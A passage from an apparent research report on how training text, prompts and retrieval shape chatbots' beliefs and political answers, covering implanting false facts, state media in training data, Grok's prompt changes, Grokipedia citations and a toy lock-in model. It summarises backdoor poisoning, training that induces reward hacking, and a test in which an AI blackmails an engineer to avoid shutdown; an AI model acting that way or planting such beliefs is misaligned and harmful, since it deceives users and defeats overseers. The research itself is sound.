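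More reasoning didn't help the model reject the claims either. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering, on six of the claims and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case it noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Models rarely reversed a position they had stated early in their reasoning.

These results suggest that an encyclopedia page has a shallower effect when a model looks it up than when the model has trained on a lot of text making the same claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to narrow this gap by training a model to treat whatever appears in a marked block of its prompt as true. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the model still gave up the claims under repeated challenge more easily than models that had learned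 them from documents. Both studies placed the claims in standing instructions rather than search results, so the comparison with retrieval is indirect. A shallow effect may be enough in practice, since most people who ask a chatbot a factual question don't dispute the answer for four turns.

The last group of tests used *probes*, simple classifiers that take the numbers a model computes while reading a statement and predict whether the statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained the probes on ordinary true and false statements. The probes then classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false, whether the claims came from documents or from a prompt.

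They then ran a much stricter test. They trained a smaller Llama model on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and searched its internal numbers for any signal that separated the false claims from true statements in general. The table gives the results by type of claim.

| Type of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Found by the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | None |
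| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Mostly held | 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | All |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | All |

The model may believe a claim even if the probe can find it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up on that. The "none" in the first row is therefore more informative than the "all" in the last two. The probe could not distinguish a plausible false claim about recent events from the model's genuine knowledge.

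Slocum and colleagues measured how plausible each false claim was to a model before training it on the documents. They recorded the probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. In most of their tests, this probability explained around 60% of the variation in how easily claims could be implanted. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 was much less useful. The easiest claims to implant seem to be those the model already gives some chance of being true.

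### How much text a belief takes

In these experiments, models began to believe false claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens at about 500 tokens per document. The main runs used 40,000 documents, or 20 million tokens, which cost about $80 per claim to generate. Belief in the more plausible claims was largely established by 10,000 documents, while belief in the least plausible ones kept increasing beyond that.

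Repeating a small set of documents worked nearly as well as writing new ones if the claim was plausible. But for one very implausible claim, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones reduced the share of answers consistent with the claim from 80% to 50%.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents and found that consistent ones that stated the claim clearly worked much better than vague or inconsistent ones. Realism mattered little; some of the original documents even had unfilled placeholders for names. It made no difference whether the documents attributed the claim to well-known institutions, invented ones or none.

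If this holds for encyclopedias, Grokipedia's weaker sources would do little to keep a model from believing its articles, even if a developer left the citations in the training text. But in the experiment, nearly all the documents on each subject agreed with each other. Earlier research that Slocum and colleagues cite suggests that when training documents conflict, how often a claim appears and how trustworthy its source seems can both affect whether the model learns it.

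Adding more kinds of document while keeping the total at 40,000 barely changed the answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased how often the model used the claim in indirect tasks. Plain explanatory text also worked less well than documents in a range of formats. Encyclopedia articles are plain explanatory text, so training on an altered one might teach a model to repeat the new version when someone asks about the subject, but not to use it when writing a travel plan or code that depends on it. A developer could remove much of that limitation by having models rewrite the article as news stories, dialogues and textbook exercises.

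### Why hidden triggers are a poor guide

A better-known result seems to suggest that far less text would be enough. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. They pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to create a backdoor stayed roughly the same across all these model and dataset sizes. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training text.

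It would be easy to conclude that an owner needs only a small, fixed number of documents to change what any model believes about a war or a politician. The experiment doesn't support this, because a trigger has no competition. Suppose that $k$ planted documents bear on a given input and that $m$ other documents in the training text bear on it too. The planted share of the relevant text is

$$\text{share} = \frac{k}{k + m}$$

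An attacker picks a trigger that rarely appears elsewhere, so $m$ is close to zero and the share stays close to 1 however large the training set becomes. For a contested claim about the world, $m$ can be large and grows with the training set. In a hypothetical case with 1,000 planted documents and 4,000 others on a subject, the planted documents make up 20% of the text. If the developer collects ten times as much ordinary text, their share falls to about 2.4%.

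Models do more than count documents, so the formula is only a rough guide. Obscure subjects, for which $m$ is small, are closer to the trigger case, whereas $m$ is very large for gravity. Slocum and colleagues still got a model to use a false law of gravity some of the time, but they trained it on the false documents last, alongside only an equal number of ordinary web pages.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

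Developers also write documents to give a model a better character. The idea is that a language model learns from its training text what an AI assistant is like, and behaves accordingly when told it is one. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this idea in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, using documents about Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how trainers score its work. The documents described this behaviour without demonstrating it. The trained model exploited such flaws more or less often depending on what the documents stated. Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

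In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch, so their experiment is closer than the others to changing what goes into pretraining. They trained four models with 6.9 billion weights, each on roughly 550 billion tokens. The first received ordinary web text, and the second received the same kind of text with most material about AI removed. The other two received ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

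Each question presented a scenario and two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival at the expense of the people it worked for. The table shows how often each model chose that action before any post-training. The researchers had written documents about scenarios like those in the first set of questions, but none for the second set.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
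|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and only the good ones affected the second set of questions. A model choosing at random between the two options would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may mean that it had no firm tendency either way. If so, the good documents only had to create a tendency, which is easier than reversing one. A 1% share is also more than Wikipedia gets in most recent training mixtures, and Tice and colleagues had written about 2,800 good documents for each matching question. That is within the range at which Slocum and colleagues saw false claims take hold, although the training runs were very different.

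The effect partly survived post-training. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained with good documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with bad documents spread throughout its pretraining behaved slightly better than the ordinary one. Nobody has convincingly explained this, though the researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added the bad documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm persisted.

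A version that received the good documents only in the last 1% of pretraining used about a tenth as much added text as the version that received them throughout, and after post-training it chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2%. This is better evidence than test scores on mathematics or Arabic that a developer can shift a model's outlook by choosing the last documents it is trained on. But it comes from small models, each trained only once, and from forced choices between two written options. The added text also lowered the models' average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

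Anthropic uses the technique on the models it sells. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on stories about AI systems that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's published account of how Claude should act and why. The researchers tested the models with a fictional scenario in which an AI agent has the means to blackmail an engineer and learns that he is about to shut it down. Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither the constitution nor the stories dealt directly with such scenarios. In a smaller Claude model, the improvement lasted through further training with rewards.

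The team also converted its documents into chats in which a user asks a question and the assistant replies with the same information. The documents taught the content of the constitution better than the chats did. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because models pick up most of their knowledge from documents during pretraining, while chats mainly teach them how to use it. Chats full of unfamiliar claims might also teach a model that the assistant makes things up. If this explanation is right, an encyclopedia is a good format for changing what a model knows.

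Training on the desired behaviour alone had a surprisingly small effect. The team collected about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. Training on these cut the average rate of bad behaviour across three tests from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also contained good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well on those tests and better in a broader automated audit.

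Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was setting out research priorities, not reporting an experiment, so his remark doesn't refute the earlier measurements. The two accounts also partly agree. Kutasov and colleagues had found that training on close copies of a test improved behaviour on that test but little else, and the blackmail rate was still 19% after their best document training.

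They also found that a model trained on the documents gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". It had learned the description of Claude more thoroughly than it had adopted that description in its own answers. This gap could matter for any curated corpus. For example, a model trained on Grokipedia could learn what Grokipedia says about a subject without repeating it when asked about the subject. Having the site's name in the text might make this more likely, and a developer could remove the name.

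### Stated values and undisclosed slant

The method works the same way whether the documents teach honesty or a flattering history of the company's owner. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that bad actors could use any technique for shaping a model's values, and leave the choice of values to others.

The claims in these documents differ in whether they are about the model or about the world. The statement that Claude does not blackmail people can become true because a developer trains Claude on a document containing it, but training cannot change the temperature at which cakes bake or what happened at an inauguration. A developer has to give its model some character and can reasonably claim the right to choose it, but that gives the developer no special authority over facts that don't depend on the model.

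The cases also differ in what developers disclose. Anthropic publishes the constitution, so users can compare Claude's behaviour with it and complain about a mismatch. Tice and colleagues released their documents as well as their models, so critics can examine the text. A published list of principles is weaker evidence than the documents, because thousands of machine-written stories could carry assumptions that aren't in the principles. If a slant is undisclosed, a user who notices an odd answer has nothing to compare it with and can't tell whether the developer intended it.

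The boundary is sometimes unclear. A document that teaches a model to answer political questions fairly needs examples of fair answers, which contain claims about politics. Musk's plan to retrain Grok on rewritten text is also a mixed case, because he announced it publicly but the company has not published a full account of what counts as an error to delete.

### From one claim to a whole encyclopedia

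An encyclopedia slanted by its owner differs from these experiments because it contains many changes, most of them mild. Mild changes should be the easiest for a model to accept. The model's belief in the false law of gravity did not last because it contradicted so much else that the model had learned. Calling Governor DeWine a "longstanding pro-life advocate" is accurate and changes only the emphasis, so even long reasoning would not reveal a contradiction.

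Consistent documents worked much better, so changes that support one another should also be easier to implant than isolated ones. One model rewriting millions of articles under the same instructions would produce more consistent text than thousands of volunteers. But Slocum and colleagues tested separate facts. They list large, connected systems of belief and beliefs about values as open questions.

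The limited evidence on how changes spread is mixed. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a forum report on small Llama models, reports that teaching a model with 3 billion weights one false claim moved related beliefs in the expected direction. It also moved unrelated beliefs that should not have changed. In the model with 8 billion weights, the unrelated beliefs were more stable, but the related ones sometimes barely moved. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that after training on liberal or conservative conversations, the change in a model's answers faded as questions got further from the original topics. The training still affected results on a separate test for gender bias. An encyclopedia covers so many topics that few political questions would be far from one of its articles.

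The main reason to expect a weaker effect from an encyclopedia is that it has much less text per claim. Five passes over a 9,000-word Grokipedia article would come to about 60,000 tokens, spread over hundreds of claims. Slocum and colleagues needed at least 1 million tokens for a single claim, even though they trained the model on that text last. An altered article on its own would probably do little to change a model's beliefs about a well-covered subject.

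Rewriting can make up much of the difference. SYNTH, the machine-written dataset used for Soofi S, has roughly 1 million English tokens per source article, or 2 million over the two planned passes. Those tokens cover everything in the article and are mixed with 20 trillion others, so they would affect the model's belief in any one claim less than the same number did in the experiments. But the developers of Soofi S chose this quantity for ordinary reasons, and a company could do the same with its own encyclopedia without an unusual budget or training method.

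In these experiments, models trained on a single false claim tended to bring it up in conversations where it was barely relevant, until Slocum and colleagues mixed in ordinary web pages and changed the training to suppress this. An encyclopedia would also avoid this side effect, because it spreads its changes over many subjects and a model trained on it would have no single topic to keep bringing up.

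## What deployed chatbots say and cite

Outsiders can question commercial chatbots and compare the answers across languages, developers and dates, but they can't retrain ChatGPT or Grok on a different encyclopedia. Questioning chatbots is closer to ordinary use than experimenting on a small model, but it makes causes harder to identify, because an answer may come from the training text, post-training, the system prompt or a page the chatbot has just looked up.

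### State media in the training text

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to trace a state-controlled source through to commercial chatbots' answers, though it concerns news rather than encyclopedias. It combines six studies, most of them about China. The team includes both researchers who earlier compared Baidu Baike with Chinese Wikipedia.

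They compared the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set drawn from web crawls, with two collections of state-coordinated text: news articles that the state had scripted, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's website, the team broke each document into five-word sequences and counted a match if these had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with those of a state article.

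About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is about 41 times the share of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned the party's plenums, its major policy meetings, 24% matched. The threshold of 0.2 is fairly low, so some matches may be independent articles that quote official phrases at length.

Commercial models might not be trained on CulturaX, so the team also tested the models directly. They gave each model the first half of distinctive phrases from state media and checked whether it produced the second half. The models did so 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. The models were probably trained on the state text or on pages that copied it.

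To test how such text affects a model, the researchers further pretrained Meta's Llama 2 13B on it. They chose this model because its original data contained little or no Chinese state media, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, compared with about 50% if the training had made no difference. After 64,000 articles, the model described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

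Other copies of the model were trained on general state media or ordinary Chinese web text. Scripted news had the largest effect and ordinary text the smallest, so more Chinese text alone does not explain the shift. Some of the shift carried over into other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. The 6,400 articles fall within the range of 2,000 to 10,000 documents at which Slocum and colleagues saw models adopt single false claims. In both experiments, the models were trained on the chosen text last, which probably strengthened its effect.

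If commercial models had learned from the same material, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine annotators compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each had come from, and rated the Chinese one as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the result was close to chance. When language models did the rating, the figure was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Questions from real users produced the same pattern. The paper audited models that are now old, but the team has since repeated the audits on current ones, all of which still gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

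The last study covered 37 countries whose main language is not widely spoken elsewhere. In countries with less press freedom, the models described the government more favourably in the local language than in English. The language made little difference in countries with a free press.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison across countries is only correlational. The gap between Chinese and English answers could also arise because ordinary people in China censor their own writing, or because a model adjusts its answer to the likely reader. Only the Llama experiment isolates the effect of the text. Still, the studies together make it likely that a government has shifted the answers of models it does not own or regulate.

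A single owner can supply a much larger share of the text in a language with few web pages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text in web crawls. In the English crawls, outlets under government editorial control accounted for 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

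### Chinese models on political questions

Chinese law restricts both the training text and the answers of Chinese developers' models. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public. According to CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, 611 services had registered by November 2025.

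In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu tried to separate the effect of these rules from the effect of the training data. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, 100 times each. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%. Some answers were invented. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

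Pan and Xu's results are hard to explain by slanted or missing Chinese training text alone. If that were the whole cause, the Chinese models should have behaved much like the American ones when questioned in English. They refused somewhat less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far fewer of the 30 less sensitive questions. The version of ChatGLM in the study, which predates the 2023 rules, refused least. One early model is weak evidence about the rules, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

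Later audits still find a gap between Chinese and Western models, though it varies a great deal from model to model. In its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the US government agency NIST found that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. An earlier NIST evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models. As an American agency, NIST is not a disinterested judge of Chinese competitors, but academic audits have also found a gap in the same direction.

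*InfoOps Bench* (2026) shows that several mechanisms can produce the same kind of refusal. It tested 19 models on harmless political claims and on claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests and 18% of the critical ones. The compliance rate of Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 64 percentage points lower for the critical requests, but the company's own filter blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts, and those refusals aren't evidence of what the model had learned.

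Researchers disagree about whether DeepSeek's restrictions are in the model itself or in how companies run it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics. R1's answers differed markedly from the group's, but answers from a version hosted by Amazon did not, which suggests that much of the difference depends on how a company runs the model. However, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the censorship passed from R1 to models trained on its output. A filter around R1 would not easily produce that result unless the filter's refusals were among the training examples. Both findings could be right if Amazon's version differs in some undocumented way, or if the two teams asked different kinds of questions.

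Counting refusals may also become less useful. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), an audit of models that interpret images, describes a shift from refusing to answering with the state's framing. Users can recognise a refusal but may not notice that a fluent description takes an official point of view.

American models can also be uneven in which governments they will criticize. In tests run from Australia, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, gave ten commercial models identical requests for political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about five freer countries. According to Osmonbekov, Claude Sonnet 4 produced every protest flyer the testers requested against Donald Trump and King Charles but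 none against Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting the monarch in its written reasoning for most of its refusals about Thailand and Cambodia. Those refusals seem to reflect misplaced caution about the law more than absorbed propaganda.

### Grok under changing instructions

Grok provides a better test of what instructions alone can do, because xAI publishes its system prompts and changed them repeatedly in 2025. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right* describes how the newspaper's reporters recreated earlier versions of the chatbot by supplying system prompts from different dates through its API. The reporters then asked 41 political questions from the polling organisation NORC.

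One of the questions put to Grok was whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, it declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, changes to the prompt had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions.

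The July instructions also had effects that xAI did not want. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the company had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, then restored an earlier prompt with similar wording on 15 July. In May, after another prompt change, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that xAI blamed the May incident on an unauthorised modification. It also quotes an expert who doubted that anyone could determine the cause of the July posts without seeing the training data.

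WBUR (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk replied that he would fix the answer by morning. The answer changed overnight to low fertility rates, one of Musk's long-standing concerns.

Retrieval also caused problems for Grok 4. xAI said, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, that when users asked for the model's opinion, it searched for what Musk or the company had said on the subject. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI changed the prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis.

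Grok's answers on social questions such as abortion and discrimination stayed on the left despite the changes to its prompts, and Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that they moved further left as its answers on economic questions moved right. The version that xAI sold to businesses, which ran without the editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. Most of the public chatbot's slant in the summer of 2025 therefore seems to have come from its instructions rather than its weights.

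Later measurements cannot separate the causes as clearly. *PoliticsBench* (2026) rated eight models in role-play on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok's mean was −7.8, but its scores varied so widely between scenarios that the mean was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A test with few questions could easily have put Grok on either side of the centre.

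Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, found that Grok's answers also depend on the person asking. He ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In each, the user revealed a randomly assigned political outlook, asked a question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Grok 4.3 avoided taking a side on abortion 85% of the time. When it did take one, its answers averaged 0.07 with strongly conservative users and 4.05 with strongly liberal ones, on a scale from 0 to 10 where lower scores are closer to a total ban. GPT's answers were further towards legal abortion, averaging about 4.8 with the conservative group and 8.4 with the liberal group.

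Grok scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus on climate change when the user had revealed no political views, but only 6.8 with strongly sceptical users. About a quarter of its answers to sceptics said that the warming was mostly natural and the threat exaggerated. The scores of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral hardly changed. No system, including Grok, made any concessions to users who sympathised with Nazism.

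Timoneda also compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 3, which xAI released before it opened Grokipedia. Grok 4.3 no longer accommodated liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservative ones. A score for its average position would not have shown this change. The change is what one might expect if Grok had learned from Grokipedia, but new post-training examples or an unpublished filter could also have caused it. Timoneda notes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step in a model's development produced its behaviour.

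### Whether an owner needs a corpus

The Grok episodes give a serious reason not to worry about encyclopedias at all. Musk got the answers he wanted within days, at almost no cost, by using a few sentences of instructions. Rewriting millions of articles and retraining a model takes months and may not work. Post-training is slower than changing a prompt but still needs far less text than pretraining. In the Chinese audits, too, rules about answers seem to explain more of the refusals than the training text does. An owner who wants to control a chatbot's answers to 50 well-known political questions would therefore do much better to start with instructions or post-training than with an encyclopedia.

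One advantage of a corpus for an owner is that it is harder to see than instructions. Reporters could reconstruct Grok's history because each instruction was a readable sentence with a date, but a fact missing from a training set leaves no such trace. Post-training doesn't leave one either. It took a Business Insider investigation to reveal that xAI had told the workers who rate Grok's answers to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", CBS News reports. A published encyclopedia is arguably easier to inspect than those ratings, although a private training copy would not be.

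A corpus also covers topics for which nobody wrote an instruction. A general command to be "politically incorrect" changed Grok's answers on economics, didn't change its views on abortion, and led it to praise Hitler. The people who wrote the command could not foresee all its effects or write a separate rule for every county commissioner, but encyclopedia articles already contain those details. Post-training can spread a general outlook, as Graham and colleagues showed with 200 economics answers, but it would not teach a model how a particular commissioner voted. Claims learned from documents also hold up better than prompted ones when users challenge them, according to Slocum and colleagues. A corpus could therefore help a company give its chatbot a consistent account of many obscure subjects, which a prompt can't do.

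The most important advantage of a corpus seems to be that it can affect other companies' models. xAI's system prompt did not reach xAI's own business customers or people using Claude. Text on the open web can enter any developer's crawl unless somebody excludes it. Chinese state media is the best example so far, although neither the *Nature* study nor the Oversight Board's report shows that Beijing set out to manipulate American models. The effects of post-training can also spread to another company's model, but only if that company chooses to train on the first model's output.

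The objection also overlooks that an owner can use the methods together. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that most of a model's political stances seem to predate post-training. An owner whose prompts kept failing, as xAI's did on social questions, would therefore have a reason to change the training text. Musk announced a plan to do this in June 2025, and Axios reports that he also asked the public to send him "divisive facts".

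### How often assistants cite Grokipedia

The Guardian reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT and other assistants were citing Grokipedia. The best public count comes from Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking websites in search results. Koch and Posztos report its finding that AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March.

The same company counted 24.9 million citations of Wikipedia, about 70 for every citation of Grokipedia, according to Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia: Which Matters More for Brands?* (2026). Wikipedia has somewhat more articles, but the ratio per article is still more than 50 to one. Everything-PR was still using these figures in October, and there seems to be no newer public count for Grokipedia, so the figures don't show whether Grokipedia's share has grown.

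Wikipedia's position looks secure for now. It ranks second in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), which Ahrefs keeps up to date, behind Reddit and ahead of Amazon, Forbes and Business Insider. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports that government health agencies, regulators and research sites have climbed in ChatGPT's American rankings while sites that explain things have fallen. If this continues, it would disadvantage all encyclopedias, including those written by AI developers.

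Such counts depend on the method used to collect the answers. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test of whether Google results or OpenAI's API could stand in for the citations that ChatGPT users see. Both matched the cited websites more often than the exact pages. A citation total for the whole of Grokipedia is therefore more reliable than a list of its most-cited articles, but researchers would need that list to find out which claims users are reading.

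A citation also shows little about how much the source influenced the answer. A chatbot may cite Grokipedia for a date of birth that every source agrees on, or it may rely on Grokipedia for its whole account of a minor politician because the search found little else. The total of 356,000 includes both kinds of citation.

Southern reports that ChatGPT did not search the web for most of its answers to logged-out users of the free version. For those users, what the model learned in training matters more than how any website ranks.

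### How reading shifts a model's stated views

A page that a chatbot looks up affects its answer to the question at hand, and might also shift its answers to other questions in the same conversation, as Graham and colleagues' test with a system prompt suggested. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and plastic bags. The models answered the questions before and after reading works by or about a political thinker. The reading ran to as much as 80,000 words, and its 14 topics were half conservative and half progressive.

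The study measured the model's stated views and its behaviour. To state a view, the model chose whether to support or oppose a statement. In the behaviour test, it chose between actions that implied a stance, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies a view on eating meat. In a separate condition, the model did its own research on the web instead of reading a supplied text. The table shows how often the answer changed.

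| Model | Stated view, after reading | Behaviour, after reading | Stated view, after research | Behaviour, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 23.6% |

These percentages count changes in both directions, so they overstate how far the models moved towards the politics of the texts they read. GPT-5's net shift was about 7 points after conservative texts and 1 point after progressive ones. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question, but stated views tended to move towards the politics of the text. The researchers think conservative texts could shift the models further because most of the models started out on the left.

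The researchers blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question, but this did not consistently reduce the shift for Grok 4 or DeepSeek-V3.1. The text's general outlook seems to have mattered more than its particular claims.

A Grokipedia article is far shorter than these books, and a chatbot usually reads it alongside other pages. The web research condition is closer to this situation, and it changed stated views much less, perhaps because the research software passed on short excerpts and summaries instead of whole documents. One slanted article would therefore probably have little effect on a chatbot's general politics, but an assistant that spent hours reading Grokipedia for a long report might be more affected.

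All of these models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. Geng and colleagues measured the shifts right after the reading, so how long they last is unknown. This matters most for assistants that carry notes from one conversation into the next.

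## Models and simulations of lock-in

An AI developer's encyclopedia could have a larger effect over several generations of models than on any one of them. Suppose a model writes the encyclopedia, as Grok does for Grokipedia, and the next model trains on it. Readers might pick up its claims from the articles or from a chatbot and repeat them in their own writing, which later models train on. Meanwhile, independent reference works might lose readers and contributors. DiResta fears that this leads to parallel realities, each "fed into its own machines, and reflected back as truth". *Lock-in* is the state in which views become hard to revise because models, reference works and readers keep reinforcing one another.

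Nobody has watched this loop run all the way round. The evidence comes from theory, simulations and experiments on its separate links.

### A simple model of the loop

A toy model, invented for illustration and not fitted to any data, shows what the loop depends on. Let $h$ be the slant of independent text on some subject and $b$ the slant of the current model, on a scale where independent text starts at 0. Before each round of training, the owner has the model rewrite the encyclopedia, which adds a slant $s$. The owner's corpus has weight $w$ in the text on that subject. The next model's slant is

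$$b_{\text{next}} = (1-w)\,h + w\,(b+s)$$

With $s = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, the slant goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. It never passes 1, because half of the text always pulls the model back. In general, the slant settles at

$$b = h + \frac{w s}{1-w}$$

| Weight of the owner's corpus | Slant after 1 round | After 5 rounds | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 1 |
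| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 9 |

The fraction $w/(1-w)$ is the ratio of the owner's text to independent text, so halving the amount of independent text doubles the added slant. An encyclopedia's share of all training text is usually far below 0.1, but its share of the text on an obscure subject could reach 0.5.

So far the independent text has stayed where it was. Now suppose its writers also learn from the model, and in each round their text moves a fraction $k$ of the way towards it:

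$$h_{\text{next}} = (1-k)\,h + k\,b$$

The slant no longer settles. The gap between the model and the independent text becomes constant at $ws/(1-w+k)$, and both keep moving by $k$ times that gap each round. With $s = 1$, $w = 0.5$ and $k = 0.1$, they drift by about 0.083 per round, or one unit every 12 rounds.

The drift never stops because nothing in these equations pulls the text back towards the facts. If reporters, scientists and archivists keep checking the facts, their work might move independent text a fraction $r$ of the way back to 0 in each round. The drift then stops when independent text reaches $k/r$ times $ws/(1-w)$. For $w = 0.5$ and $k = 0.1$, this limit is 1 if $r$ is 0.1 and 5 if $r$ is 0.02. Lock-in therefore depends on whether independent sources survive and whether their writers still consult anything besides the model.

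It is also pessimistic to assume that the owner keeps adding the same slant forever. An owner with a particular view would probably stop once the encyclopedia expressed it. The slant could not then grow without limit, but independent text would still move towards the owner's view. With the same $w$ and $k$, and no correction from outside, the text would move halfway to that view in about 15 rounds.

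### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a related feedback loop that has no owner and involves no encyclopedia. A chatbot learns from its users' opinions, and the users learn from the chatbot. Each user treats the chatbot as an independent source, although it is partly repeating what that user told it. Users therefore count their own opinions twice and become overconfident in them. The chatbot then learns this overconfidence, and the process repeats.

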